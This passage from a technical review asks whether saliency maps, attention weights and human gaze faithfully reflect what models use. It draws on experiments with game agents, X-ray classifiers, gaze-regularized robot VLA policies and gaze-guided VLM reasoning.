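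Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which the right map would differ from a random network's map. In one, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed this version of the test, as plain gradients did. They conclude that the test is too weak to rank saliency methods, though they agree that a map should depend on the model it explains.

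Their objection defends guided backpropagation but complicates gaze comparisons. When a picture has one obvious object, a person, a trained network and a random network may all pick it out, so a match among them is weak evidence of learning. Frames with several prominent objects, only some of which matter, are more informative. It would also help to report, as Guo and colleagues did, how well a random network matches human gaze on the same frames.

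Researchers still use the random-weight test on newer designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a transformer that classifies images and found that the maps changed a great deal when the weights were random. Passing the test shows that a map depends on the model, but not that it correctly identifies the regions the model used.

### Are attention weights explanations?

Several of the comparisons with human gaze, including those by Sood, Lin and Christian and their colleagues, used attention weights. Researchers disagree about what these weights explain. The dispute began before most of those comparisons appeared, and its main experiments used text models.

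Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain an output, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, and changing the weights should change the output. They tested this mainly on LSTMs that read a text in both directions and then weight the words with an attention layer.

The weights agreed only weakly with gradients. Jain and Wallace measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the words in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation averaged about 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts. For a simpler model that processed each word separately, it was about 0.65 on both. Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM mixes the words before the attention layer weights them. If so, a high weight at "waste" may also reflect the surrounding words.

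Changing the attention weights often made little difference to the output. In one negative film review, the model gave a high weight to "waste". Jain and Wallace found another set of weights that favoured "was" instead, and the model's output stayed at 0.01, which meant strongly negative. Randomly shuffling the weights among the words changed the output by a median of only 0.006. But in hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words determine the answer, changing the weights usually did change the output.

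Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that no trained model had produced these alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for them one text at a time, after detaching the attention layer from the parts of the network that compute its weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four other tests, using F1, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1:

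1. Give every word the same weight. In two news-sorting tasks this lowered F1 by less than 0.01, so the model hardly needed attention and the weights had little to explain. For the diabetes records, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
2. Train the same model from several random starting points. Where the weights vary widely between runs anyway, finding a different set that gives the same output is less surprising.
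3. Give the weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. On the diabetes records, this network reached 0.753 with the LSTM's weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights.
4. Train a complete second model that makes the same predictions with different weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter managed this in all four tasks they tried, but the differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. In three of the tasks, the new weights were also much less useful to the simpler network.

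The third test is good evidence that attention weights are more than arbitrary numbers, since they helped a network that hadn't produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that the fourth supports Jain and Wallace, because two models can give the same answers with different weights. They conclude that whether attention counts as explanation depends on which kind of explanation one wants, a plausible one or a faithful one.

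If a reader's fixations and a model's attention weights favour the same words, both have probably picked out informative parts of the text, but the model may still have reached its answer in another way. Saliency maps in general can be altered without changing a model's behaviour, so the same behaviour can come with a stronger or weaker gaze match.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) later found a similar gap between attention and behaviour in a language model that was told not to use a particular word. In cases where the model would very likely have used the word without the instruction, the instruction's mention of the word received an average attention weight of 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it failed. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. These are averages over many attention heads, so they could hide a difference in a few of them. The paper calls attention weights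 a "routing" signal because they show where information comes from but not whether the model uses it.

These experiments involved only text, and their results may not carry over to VLMs or VLAs, which also process images. But the same question applies to the attention head in Molmo that Christian and colleagues selected because it closely matched human gaze. To find out whether Molmo relies on that head, someone would have to disable it and check whether the model's answers change.

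### Changing the game to test the map

People often infer an agent's strategy from its saliency map. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about game-playing and similar agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour rather than just describing where it was focusing. Only three came with additional evidence, such as an experiment that added an object to the scene.

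Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own in versions of Breakout and Amidar that let them change the game's state directly. In Amidar, the player moves through a maze and avoids enemies, much as in Pac-Man.

A well-known claim about Breakout is that agents learn to open a tunnel through the wall of bricks and aim the ball at it to reach the bricks at the top. Atrey and colleagues tested an agent whose saliency map was bright around such a tunnel. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel. But the area around the tunnel became dimmer when they slid the bricks to the left and brighter when they slid them to the right. Mirroring the whole scene, including the ball and paddle, didn't reproduce the original pattern either. The agent's response depended on where the tunnel was, so it hadn't learned a general rule about tunnels.

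Atrey and colleagues, who knew the method well, based their second claim on maps of Amidar in which enemies seemed to become brighter as they approached the player. The measurements didn't support this pattern. Over 1,000 frames, two of the five enemies showed a weak correlation in that direction (about −0.3), and the others showed almost none or the reverse. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or farther away, every correlation was within 0.07 of zero.

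The third test altered the points display in Amidar, which was often as bright on the map as the player's own character. Atrey and colleagues froze the displayed score, made it count down, set it to random values or reset it to zero at intervals. The agent played worse to varying degrees, typically because it died early, but the display's brightness on the map hardly changed. Changes in brightness and changes in reward were only weakly correlated, at 0.04 to 0.27 across the interventions. Any part of a gaze match that came from the display would therefore have stayed about the same while the agent's play got worse.

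Atrey and colleagues conclude that you can't infer an agent's behaviour from a saliency map. Their result does partly support the map, which indicated that the agent depended on the score display. The agent played worse when the display was altered. But the map didn't show how the agent used the score or which changes would make it play worse.

### Looking without noticing

Gaze maps have a similar weakness, because people can look directly at something and fail to notice it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness when the object is fully visible but unexpected and the person is concentrating on something else.

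Drew and colleagues (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, had 24 radiologists search CT scans for lung nodules, which are small abnormal growths. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists didn't report it. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, a review of diagnostic mistakes, eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at the gorilla. The radiologists spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it.

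A gaze map from those 12 radiologists would have a bright spot on the gorilla, although they never noticed it. Gaze supervision would push a model to respond to the gorilla, and a gaze-match score would penalize a model for ignoring it. Guo and colleagues' assumption that a fixated feature must be important therefore has a bigger problem than experts occasionally glancing at distractions, because a fixation doesn't even establish that the expert registered the object.

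The gorilla is an unusual case, however, because it was unexpected, unlike most of what a player looks at in a familiar game. It also appeared close to a nodule, so the radiologists may have had a good reason to look there, and their gaze still showed where they were searching. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) also points out that Drew and colleagues asked three increasingly specific questions about the gorilla but didn't specify exactly which answers counted as noticing it.

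Hults and colleagues nevertheless accept that "looking is not the same as seeing", and their review includes an example in which the overlooked information mattered. Nursing students monitored a simulated patient who was going into shock from loss of blood and fluid. By the review's count, 26 of 40 students looked at the relevant signs for at least a fifth of a second but didn't respond to the problem. Some may have noticed the signs without understanding them or knowing what to do. Either way, an observer with only the gaze recording would have overestimated what the students got from looking.

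Expertise may not solve this problem. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) found that professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla hidden in a print during a fingerprint-matching task. They interpret this as a sign of skill, because experts filter out information irrelevant to the task. If so, an expert's fixations could be a less reliable guide to what they take in than a novice's. In the radiology study, 20 of the 24 radiologists and all 25 people without medical training missed the gorilla, but too few people noticed it to show whether expertise helped.

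### Using a mismatch to design a test

The sceptical argument is weakest against perturbation maps, because these record how an agent's outputs change when part of the image is altered. Blurring the printed number would change the outputs of the Breakout agent that relies only on that number, but blurring the ball would not. A perturbation map would therefore show the agent's mistake, even if the map looked implausible to a person.

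Atrey and colleagues accept that these maps involve interventions, but object that the interventions change pixels rather than the state of the game. A half-blurred ball never occurs in Breakout, so an agent's response to it may reveal little about how the agent normally plays. Moving the ball is a better test of what the agent has learned about it, because the game could have generated the resulting frame.

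Blurring one place at a time can also hide a dependence. Jacovi and Goldberg note that heatmaps rest on the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently. Suppose a driving policy brakes fully if it detects either a red light or stopped cars ahead. When both are present, the policy still brakes if only one is blurred, so a perturbation map could be dark in both places, even though the policy would drive on if both cues disappeared. A driver who looked at the light would then seem to disagree with a policy that was using it.

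A mismatch is therefore a reason to run an experiment, as Guo and colleagues also recommend. Atrey and colleagues suggest turning each interpretation of a map into a testable claim that names the bright objects, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and the behaviour that should follow. For the fire beacon in Montezuma's Revenge, one hypothesis is that the agent hasn't learned that the beacon matters. If the agent's actions change appropriately when only the beacon moves or disappears, the hypothesis is wrong, regardless of what the maps show. Gaze can help researchers choose which object to test first, which is more useful in a crowded street than in a game with five objects.

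Jacovi and Goldberg would also reject the demand that a map be perfectly faithful. Any explanation loses some information because it simplifies the model, and they argue that researchers should ask whether it is faithful enough for a particular use. Perturbation maps are probably faithful enough to suggest which objects an agent is neglecting, but they are much less suited to showing which property of an object the agent responds to.

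In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 maze agents to reach a yellow line on a black background, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green, so an agent could detect the line through either colour. When the agents later had to choose between a red line and a green one, those with a preference split roughly evenly. Ramanauskas and Şimşek didn't draw saliency maps for this comparison, but the yellow line covers the same pixels in red as in green. A map that shows only location could therefore look the same for two agents that would make opposite choices in the new maze.

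## Does gaze training help robots when the scene changes?

Researchers can test gaze supervision directly in robot manipulation by training one policy with gaze and one without, rearranging the table, and counting how often each robot still completes the task. GABRIL improved driving about as much on unseen routes as on seen ones, but that result came from one trained agent per method. The robot studies ran many more trials, and some replaced the human gaze with substitutes to test whether it mattered where the person looked.

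Most of these robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *TAG* (2026) reports that when visual distractions make a VLA fail, the robot typically narrowly misses the object or grasps the wrong one. The arm can make the right movement in these cases, so better-aimed attention might prevent the failure.

### Turning gaze into a target for attention

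Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, described a way to train VLAs on gaze that a network had predicted. Later that year, Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GazeAct*, applied the same method to gaze recorded from people operating a robot. A VLA cuts each camera image into patches, for example a 16-by-16 grid, and training works on these patches:

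1. Make a gaze map for the image, combining several neighbouring frames.
2. Add up the map's values inside each patch and divide by the total. This gives each patch a share G of the gaze.
3. In the last layer that combines vision and language, take the attention weights that a query summarizing the instruction gives to the patches. These are the model's attention shares S.
4. Add the KL divergence between the two sets of shares, multiplied by a weight λ, to the ordinary loss for predicting the expert's actions:

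L = L_action + λ · Σ G · ln(G / S)

The query comes from the instruction, so the same image can produce different attention for "pick up the cup" and "pick up the spoon". Suppose an operator's gaze is split 0.60 on a cup, 0.30 on a plate, and 0.05 each on the gripper and the background, while the model's attention is 0.20, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.50. The KL divergence is 0.63, mostly because the model gives the cup too little attention. A weight λ of 0.001 adds 0.0006 to the loss, and a λ of 10 adds 6.3.

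After training, the robot needs only its camera images, the instruction and its own joint positions. Some other systems also need gaze while they run. In *Gaze2Act* (2026), for instance, a person looks at an object to tell the robot to handle it.

### GazeAct

Pani and colleagues collected 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks, such as opening a rice cooker and putting a pill in a pill case. Each of 20 operators demonstrated every task 15 times. They steered a two-armed robot while watching the feed from one of its three cameras on a screen, and an eye tracker recorded their gaze on that screen 300 times a second. The gaze points therefore lie on the same images that the policy receives.

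The policy uses all three cameras, but the operator could watch only one. Pani and colleagues transferred the gaze point to the other two views by calculating where the same physical point would appear, then correcting the position by matching visual details between the images. On 300 frames checked by hand, the transferred point was off by 1.36 patches on average. In a sample of five tasks, the transfer failed for 21 percent of left-wrist images and 29 percent of right-wrist images. In those cases the method used a blob at the centre of the image, so part of the "human gaze" in training was a centre bias.

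For the main test, the researchers trained π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, with and without the gaze targets. Each version made 100 attempts at each of 18 tasks. Half the attempts used the familiar set-up. In the other half, the researchers moved the objects, changed how nearby things looked or added objects that the robot had never encountered.

Training on gaze raised the overall success rate from 48.1 to 58.6 percent. In familiar scenes it rose from 55.8 to 66.8 percent, and in altered scenes from 40.3 to 50.3 percent. The gaze-trained policy did better on all 18 tasks, with gains ranging from 3 points (hammering a nail) to 25 points (putting a cup on a plate). Such a consistent result is unlikely to be due to luck in the trials, although the published confidence intervals don't cover variation between training runs.

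But the drop in success from familiar to altered scenes did not shrink: it was 15.5 points without gaze training and 16.5 points with it. The ordinary policy kept 72 percent of its success and the gaze-trained one 75 percent, a small difference. Gaze training made the robot better at the tasks in general, and the improvement carried over to altered scenes. If it had mainly stopped the robot from relying on misleading parts of the scene, the drop should have become clearly smaller. However, the altered trials mixed moved objects with new distractors. Knowing where to look solves only part of the problem when a cup has moved, because the arm must also move differently.

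### Training on predicted gaze

Few robot datasets include gaze, so Pani and Yang used GLC, a network that predicts where a person would look in first-person video. They trained π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four groups of tasks. Training with the predicted gaze raised the success rate, averaged over three training runs, from 82.0 to 90.8 percent. On a real robot, success rose in all three tasks they tried, from 32 to 44 percent, 64 to 72 percent and 30 to 40 percent.

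The gains were uneven. In LIBERO-Spatial, where the robot picks up a bowl from one of ten positions, the success rate rose from 85.9 to 95.5 percent. About half of this gain came from one position, next to the plate, where success rose from 50 to 100 percent. With the bowl in a drawer, success fell from 80 to 73 percent.

Pani and Yang also measured how much of the gaze fell within the ten patches with the most attention. The share was 19 percent before gaze training and 51 percent afterwards. GLC predicted this gaze, and its predictions were also the training target, so the increase mainly confirms that the loss worked as designed.

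Pani and Yang repeated the LIBERO-Spatial test under four kinds of disturbance:

| Disturbance | Success without gaze (%) | Success with gaze (%) | Drop without gaze | Drop with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 | 95.5 | | |
| Changed lighting | 77.2 | 89.1 | 8.7 | 6.4 |
| Camera noise | 82.1 | 91.3 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Reworded instructions | 79.1 | 89.9 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| One camera missing | 56.3 | 64.3 | 29.6 | 31.2 |

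They conclude that gaze training has a bigger advantage under visual disturbance, but the differences are small. The advantage was bigger when the lighting changed, and in two other groups of LIBERO tasks the performance drops were also 1 to 3 points smaller with gaze training. With a camera missing, however, the gaze-trained policy lost slightly more. As in GazeAct, most of its advantage was already present in the undisturbed scenes.

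In both studies, the policies trained without gaze also left plenty of room for improvement. When Pani and colleagues tried LIBERO-Spatial with newly recorded gaze, success rose from 57.9 to 69.6 percent, which is still lower than Pani and Yang's policy achieved without gaze. The set-ups differ, however, because the later test used gaze from only one camera view. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a policy trained without gaze succeeded in 96.75 percent of standard LIBERO trials. A gain of 10 points over a weak baseline may disappear with a stronger one.

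*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that success on LIBERO's standard scenes is a poor guide to success when the scene changes. A harder version, LIBERO-Plus, changes the camera position, the robot's starting position, the wording, the lighting, the background, the sensor noise and the object layout. Without extra training, the *RoboSeed* policy succeeded in 80 percent of these trials overall, with 95 percent under changed lighting but only 66 percent with a moved camera. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a higher overall success rate, 87.8 percent, but only 61 percent with a moved camera and 58 percent with a new layout. Neither Pani and Yang nor Pani and colleagues tested gaze training on LIBERO-Plus, where a moved camera would be a harder test than changed lighting.

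### Seeing sharply only where a person would look

Gaze can also determine which part of an image a robot processes in fine detail. In *Look, Focus, Act*, Chuang, Zou and colleagues (2025) recorded the gaze of an operator controlling a robot through a virtual-reality headset. The robot has two arms for handling objects and a third that moves a camera to follow the operator's head. Its policy predicts where the operator would look, then covers the image with 20 patches that are small near that point and larger towards the edges. A uniform grid of small patches would need 324, so this layout cuts the image encoder's computation by 94 percent.

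The researchers compared four policies on six simulated tasks, with and without small unfamiliar objects scattered near the ones the robot had to handle. The table gives average success rates for the versions of the policies with a pretrained image encoder.

| Image patches | Familiar scene (%) | With distractors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 324 small, uniform | 70 | 45 |
| 20 large, uniform | 66 | 36 |
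| 20, sharp at gaze from a separate predictor | 74 | 51 |
| 20, sharp at gaze predicted along with the action | 63 | 50 |

Both gaze-guided policies did better than the uniform ones when there were distractors. The version with a separate gaze predictor did best both with and without distractors, but distractors lowered its score about as much as they lowered the 324-patch policy's. The other gaze-guided version started lower but fell only about 12 points. Chuang and colleagues reported each policy's best result from ten evaluations during training, which somewhat inflates all the simulated scores.

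On a real robot, the advantage nearly disappeared. With distractors, the gaze-guided policy dropped a ball into a hoop in 56 percent of attempts, compared with 48 percent for the 324-patch policy, and inserted a toothbrush into a hole in 14 percent, compared with 18 percent. With 50 attempts each, these differences could easily be due to chance, and the evidence for the savings in computation is stronger.

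The comparison with 20 large patches shows that the benefit didn't come just from using fewer patches. But Chuang and colleagues didn't try centring the sharp region on anything other than predicted human gaze, such as the gripper or a detected object, so they didn't test whether human gaze in particular helps. Kerr and colleagues trained EyeRobot to choose where to look without using human gaze data, and their results suggest that sharp central vision can help by itself. When an experimenter put a yellow cup in the scene, the version with a sharp centre stayed on its target, a stop button. A version with uniform resolution split its attention between the cup and the button, and the experimenter could make it lose track of the button by slowly moving the cup.

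Blurring the image away from the gaze point can also reduce success. When Pani and Yang fed their VLA's standard image encoder images that were sharp only near the predicted gaze, success on LIBERO-Spatial fell from 85.9 to 78.5 percent. They suspect the blur removed useful context, such as the edges of the table. Chuang and colleagues' policies coped better, possibly because the team had pretrained an encoder specifically for its uneven patches.

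Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *GazeVLA*, later compared the *Look, Focus, Act* method with newer models on the same six tasks. The method succeeded in 43 percent of familiar trials, 14 percent with distractors and none under changed lighting. π0.5, which had no gaze training, succeeded in 41, 22 and 23 percent. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that their encoders were sensitive to lighting because they were trained on only 60,000 images. In this comparison, large-scale pretraining helped more than gaze training when the scene changed.

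Li and colleagues' own model predicts a gaze point, then uses it to guide its movement. It succeeded 49 percent of the time in familiar scenes, 28 percent with distractors and 27 percent under changed lighting. Its success rate was again higher than π0.5's in every condition, but it fell at least as much when the scene changed. The gain over π0.5 isn't due to gaze alone, because the model had also learned from a large collection of first-person human video. But in a separate test, a version trained on the same data without the gaze step did worse in both familiar and unfamiliar settings.

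### Replacing human gaze with something else

If an attention loss helps, human gaze may not be the reason. The extra loss might reduce overfitting, or any target that concentrates attention might work. Pani and colleagues tested these explanations on six of their tasks by replacing the recorded gaze with other targets, and Pani and Yang ran similar tests on LIBERO-Spatial.

| Target for the model's attention | GazeAct, six real tasks (%) | LIBERO-Spatial (%) |
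|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 59.5 | 85.9 |
| Equal attention to every patch | 49.5 | 57.1 |
| Centre of the image | 55.5 | |
| Gaze predicted from still images (DeepGaze) | | 86.3 |
| Gaze predicted from video (GLC) | 67.2 | 95.5 |
| GLC after further training on viewers' gaze | | 94.8 |
| Operators' recorded gaze | 73.5 | |

The equal-attention target shows that not every extra loss on attention helps. It's a weak comparison, though, because having to attend equally to everything puts a policy at a disadvantage. The centre target concentrates attention but did slightly worse than no target, so concentration alone isn't enough. This also suggests that GazeAct succeeded despite the centre blobs in its training data. DeepGaze, which predicts gaze on one still image at a time, gave almost no benefit, so a useful target apparently has to follow the task as it unfolds.

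In GazeAct, recorded gaze added 14 points, while GLC's predicted gaze added 7.7. Recorded gaze did better on all six tasks, which is the best evidence in these studies that an eye tracker is worth using. But GLC is also a model of human gaze, so the comparison tests whether it helps to know where a particular operator looked during a particular demonstration, not whether the information has to come from a person.

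Pani and Yang found no such benefit from real gaze. They showed people the simulated demonstrations, recorded their gaze and used it to train GLC further, but the success rate stayed about the same. The viewers weren't controlling the robot, and their gaze affected the policy only through GLC's predictions. The original version also already succeeded 95.5 percent of the time, which left little room for improvement. The GazeAct comparison is the better test because it used the gaze of the people performing the task.

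Two important controls are still missing. One is a map that marks the relevant objects without using gaze, like the VLM maps that worked at least as well as drivers' gaze. The other is gaze shuffled between images, which researchers have used with image models. Shuffling would keep the size and spread of the human maps but remove their connection to the scene.

Recorded gaze also helped somewhat more on the six tasks than on the other 12, raising success by 14 points compared with just under 9.

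How strongly training pushes the model to match its gaze target (set by λ) matters as much as the target itself. On the same six tasks, recorded gaze gave 73.5 percent success with λ at 0.001, 58.0 percent at 0.01 and 38.0 percent at 10. The middle setting was already slightly worse than using no gaze. Pani and Yang found the same pattern across LIBERO, with success rates of 90.8, 82.2 and 41.6 percent. Gaze works here as a weak hint that the model can override when predicting the right action requires something else. The robot did worst when training pushed hardest toward human gaze, much as Biswas and colleagues' driving policy with the closest gaze match drove worst.

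### The operator's task changes the gaze

Where people look also depends on how they do the task. In *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?*, Ishida, Matsubara and colleagues (2025) recorded eight people moving cutlery in four ways: with their own hands, with a handheld robot gripper, with a robot control arm used directly on the objects, and by remote control, with a second arm copying the first. People who used their hands looked mostly at the fork and the cup. With remote control, they looked at the robot's gripper much more often, probably because they couldn't feel where it was.

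Ishida and colleagues then trained policies on the same robot demonstrations and changed only the source of the gaze. For each source, they trained a network to predict gaze on the robot's images. During policy training, they left the image intact near the predicted gaze and blended fractal patterns into the rest so the policy would learn to ignore it. Each policy had 16 attempts at picking up a fork and 16 at placing it in a cup, both in the familiar scene and among distractors.

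Without gaze, average success over the two steps fell from 69 percent in the familiar scene to 28 percent with distractors. With gaze from people using their hands, it fell only from 88 to 75 percent. With gaze from remote control, the robot never picked up the fork in either scene, and its success in placing it was 19 percent in both. So what people looked at made a large difference, even with so few trials. But Ishida and colleagues note that gaze scattered over several things is also harder to predict, so some of the failures may come from the gaze predictor.

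GazeAct's operators also controlled the robot remotely, yet their gaze helped. Much of the difference is probably due to how strongly the gaze shaped training. A policy can override a loss weighted at λ = 0.001, but it can't recover parts of an image that training has covered with fractal patterns. GazeAct might still have gained more if its operators had looked less at the gripper, since the gripper's position can already be calculated from the robot's joints. In Ishida and colleagues' experiment, people looked at the objects more when they were told to.

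Ishida and colleagues' result is also an exception to the pattern in GazeAct, because natural gaze greatly reduced the drop. Their method trains the policy directly on images with disrupted backgrounds, which may be why it is robust. Gaze marks which part of the image to protect from the disruption.

Sources other than human gaze can also mark the part of the image that matters. In *Attention from Action, for Action*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built Seeker, which learns where to look only from the demonstrated actions. Seeker starts with a query based on the task and the robot's position, attends to the image three times, and updates the query after each of the first two. It then keeps the smallest set of patches that holds 80 percent of its attention and crops the image to a box around them. During training, Zhuang and colleagues also altered the image more strongly outside the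 selected patches.

On three real tasks, with 20 attempts per condition, a robot using Seeker succeeded 76.7 percent of the time in familiar scenes and 60.0 percent under new lighting or backgrounds. The best alternative cropped the image using fixed rules about the gripper's motion, and its success rate fell from 48.3 to 20.0 percent. Seeker kept 78 percent of its original success rate, while the alternative kept 41 percent. In simulation, Seeker's crops led to success 62.6 percent of the time, nearly matching the 64.2 percent for crops made with privileged information about which objects mattered at each stage.

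Seeker can fail to learn where to look when the demonstrations don't require it. If an object is always in the same place, the policy can predict the movement from the arm's position alone, so training on the actions does little to teach it to find the object in the image. An operator usually looks at the object anyway, so recorded gaze could add information about its location that the actions don't contain.

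## Is better-aimed attention what improves image models?

In the robot studies, nobody trained a policy on gaze from a different scene, so the robots may have improved for some reason other than attending to the right objects. Researchers have run this control on image models.

Gaze could improve a model in at least three ways. It could direct the model's attention to the parts of the image that determine the answer. It could act as a general regularizer, keeping the model from fitting its training data too closely, in which case gaze from the wrong image might work just as well. Or it could be a richer annotation, adding information or extra training that ordinary labels lack and helping the model regardless of where it attends.

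Only the better-evidence explanation predicts that the closer a model's attention moves to the expert's, the more accurate the model will become. Among the most accurate classifiers that Fel and colleagues compared, agreement with humans fell as accuracy rose, but those networks differed in many other ways. A fairer test changes only where one network attends.

### Correcting the saliency map

An early test of this kind used regions marked by hand instead of eye tracking. In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019, final version 2021), Viviano, Simpson and colleagues trained image classifiers with masks showing where the relevant information was. They began with the common assumption that a network with the right saliency map would perform better on new data.

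They built three datasets in which a misleading cue predicts the answer during training and points the other way in the test:

- Drawings that contain one or two crosses, which the network has to tell apart. A small box in a bottom corner gives the answer away in training, and the corners swap in the test.
- Chest X-rays from two collections, in which the network looks for an enlarged heart. In training, 90 percent of the patients with the condition come from one collection. In the test, 90 percent come from the other. The mask is a circle that leaves out the edges of the image.
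- Chest X-rays taken from the front or from behind, in which the network looks for pneumonia. The view is the misleading cue, and the masks are boxes around the signs of disease.

Viviano and colleagues compared five methods that use the masks only during training. "Masked" scrambles every pixel outside the mask. ActDiff gives the network both the scrambled and the full image and penalizes any difference between the internal features they produce. The adversarial method trains a second network to tell those features apart, while training the classifier to make them indistinguishable. GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) act on the saliency map by penalizing gradients outside the mask.

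In the drawings, the ordinary network relied on the box and got every test image wrong. With the masks, accuracy and saliency mostly improved together. The X-ray results were different. In the table, the AUC measures how well the network distinguishes patients with the disease from those without it, and guessing would score 0.5. To calculate the overlap, the researchers took the brightest pixels of the gradient map, as many as the mask contains, and divided the area they share with the mask by the total area the two cover together. All figures are averages over ten training runs.

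| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

On the pneumonia images, GradMask brought the saliency maps closest to the boxes, but its AUC was no better than guessing. ActDiff had the best AUC, but its maps overlapped the boxes slightly less than the ordinary network's did. For enlarged hearts, the networks trained on masked images had the best AUC, but their average saliency map showed even more reliance on the patients' shoulders than before. ActDiff and GradMask improved both AUC and overlap on the heart images, which gives some support to the better-evidence explanation.

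Some of the misleading information may have been inside the box. X-rays taken from the front and from behind differ in the lungs as well as at the edges, so a network that attended only to the inside of the box could still detect which view was used.

Masks helped only when the training data contained a misleading cue. When Viviano and colleagues removed the cue, ordinary networks reached an AUC of 0.93 on the heart task and 0.76 on pneumonia. No method beat either figure by more than 0.01, and training on masked images cut the pneumonia AUC to 0.50. If the masks had acted as a general regularizer, they would probably have helped a little without the cue too, so the gains under distribution shift seem to come from what the masks hid.

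The study used only one network design and fairly small datasets. The researchers also chose each method's settings using validation images in which the cue was already reversed. A developer who doesn't know about the cue would have no such images. Still, the study gave an early warning that correcting a model's attention map does not always improve the model.

### Gaze as a guide to written reasoning

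Some VLMs now write out their reasoning before they answer and attach image coordinates to each step, so that a remark about a line on a chart comes with a point on that line. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, released in November 2026, used gaze to teach a VLM where to put these points. The researchers tracked the eyes of 58 people over 7,109 trials, in which the participants answered questions about charts, counted objects or searched crowded pictures. The gaze reached the model indirectly:

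1. A large VLM, Qwen3.5-122B, received an image, a question and a list of one person's fixations, but not the correct answer. It wrote 25 versions of the reasoning, with coordinates.
2. An automatic check removed versions with wrong answers, contradictions or needless repetition.
3. A smaller VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, learned to write the remaining versions from the image and question alone.
4. Reinforcement learning then trained the smaller model further. It rewarded correct answers and, to a small extent, proper formatting, but not a match with gaze.

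The main comparison varied how closely the large VLM had to follow the fixations. In one condition, it had to write a reasoning step for every fixation. In another, it could choose among the fixations but not add other locations. In a third, the fixations were a guide that it could ignore or supplement. Another condition had no gaze data, and in two more the researchers shuffled the fixation lists so that each image came with gaze from a different image.

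To measure gaze match, the researchers turned a model's reported points into a map q, with a bump at each point and a thin, even layer over the whole image. With u as the density of a completely even map and h₁ to h_N as a person's fixations, the match is

match = (1/N) Σ log₂(q(hⱼ) / u)

If the map is four times as dense as an even one at one fixation and equally dense at another, the logarithms are 2 and 0, and the match is their average, 1 bit per fixation. Half of a person's fixations predict the other half with a match of 1.97 bits. The table gives accuracy averaged over six benchmarks.

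| Training | Accuracy (%) | Match (bits) | Accuracy after RL (%) | Match after RL (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.5 | 0.46 | | |
| No gaze | 64.2 | 0.71 | 68.8 | 0.99 |
| A step for every fixation | 55.9 | 1.04 | 65.3 | 1.03 |
| A step for every fixation, shuffled | 55.8 | 0.01 | | |
| Chosen fixations only | 62.8 | 0.82 | 67.3 | 0.99 |
| Loose guide | 65.3 | 0.84 | 68.8 | 1.15 |
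| Loose guide, shuffled | 63.4 | 0.68 | | |

When the large VLM had to explain every fixation, shuffling the gaze removed almost the entire match but did not change accuracy. This is only weak evidence that well-aimed gaze does nothing for accuracy, because the original model already scored 55.5 percent and training on every fixation had added hardly any accuracy that shuffling could remove. The researchers found that this model kept returning to places it had already examined, which often led to confusion and loops.

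The loose guide is a better test because it did produce a gain. Correct gaze gave 1.9 points more than shuffled gaze and 1.1 points more than no gaze. Shuffling was a mild treatment in this condition, though, because the large VLM was instructed to trust the image whenever the fixations disagreed with it. It seems to have ignored much of the wrong gaze, since the resulting match of 0.68 is close to the 0.71 of the version trained without gaze.

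The guide's small advantage over no gaze came mainly from visual search, where accuracy was 52.9 percent with the guide and 49.9 percent without it. On charts, the guide slightly reduced accuracy. The overall one-point difference is weak evidence because the published margins of error cover repeated testing of a trained model, not repeated training.

Most of the improvement fits the richer-annotation explanation. The version without gaze gained 8.7 points over the original model, and the version with the loose guide gained 9.8, so nearly nine-tenths of the benefit came from imitating a larger model's reasoning. When the researchers trained on only parts of the guided examples, the written steps without coordinates gave 61.9 percent, and the coordinates without the steps gave 58.6 percent.

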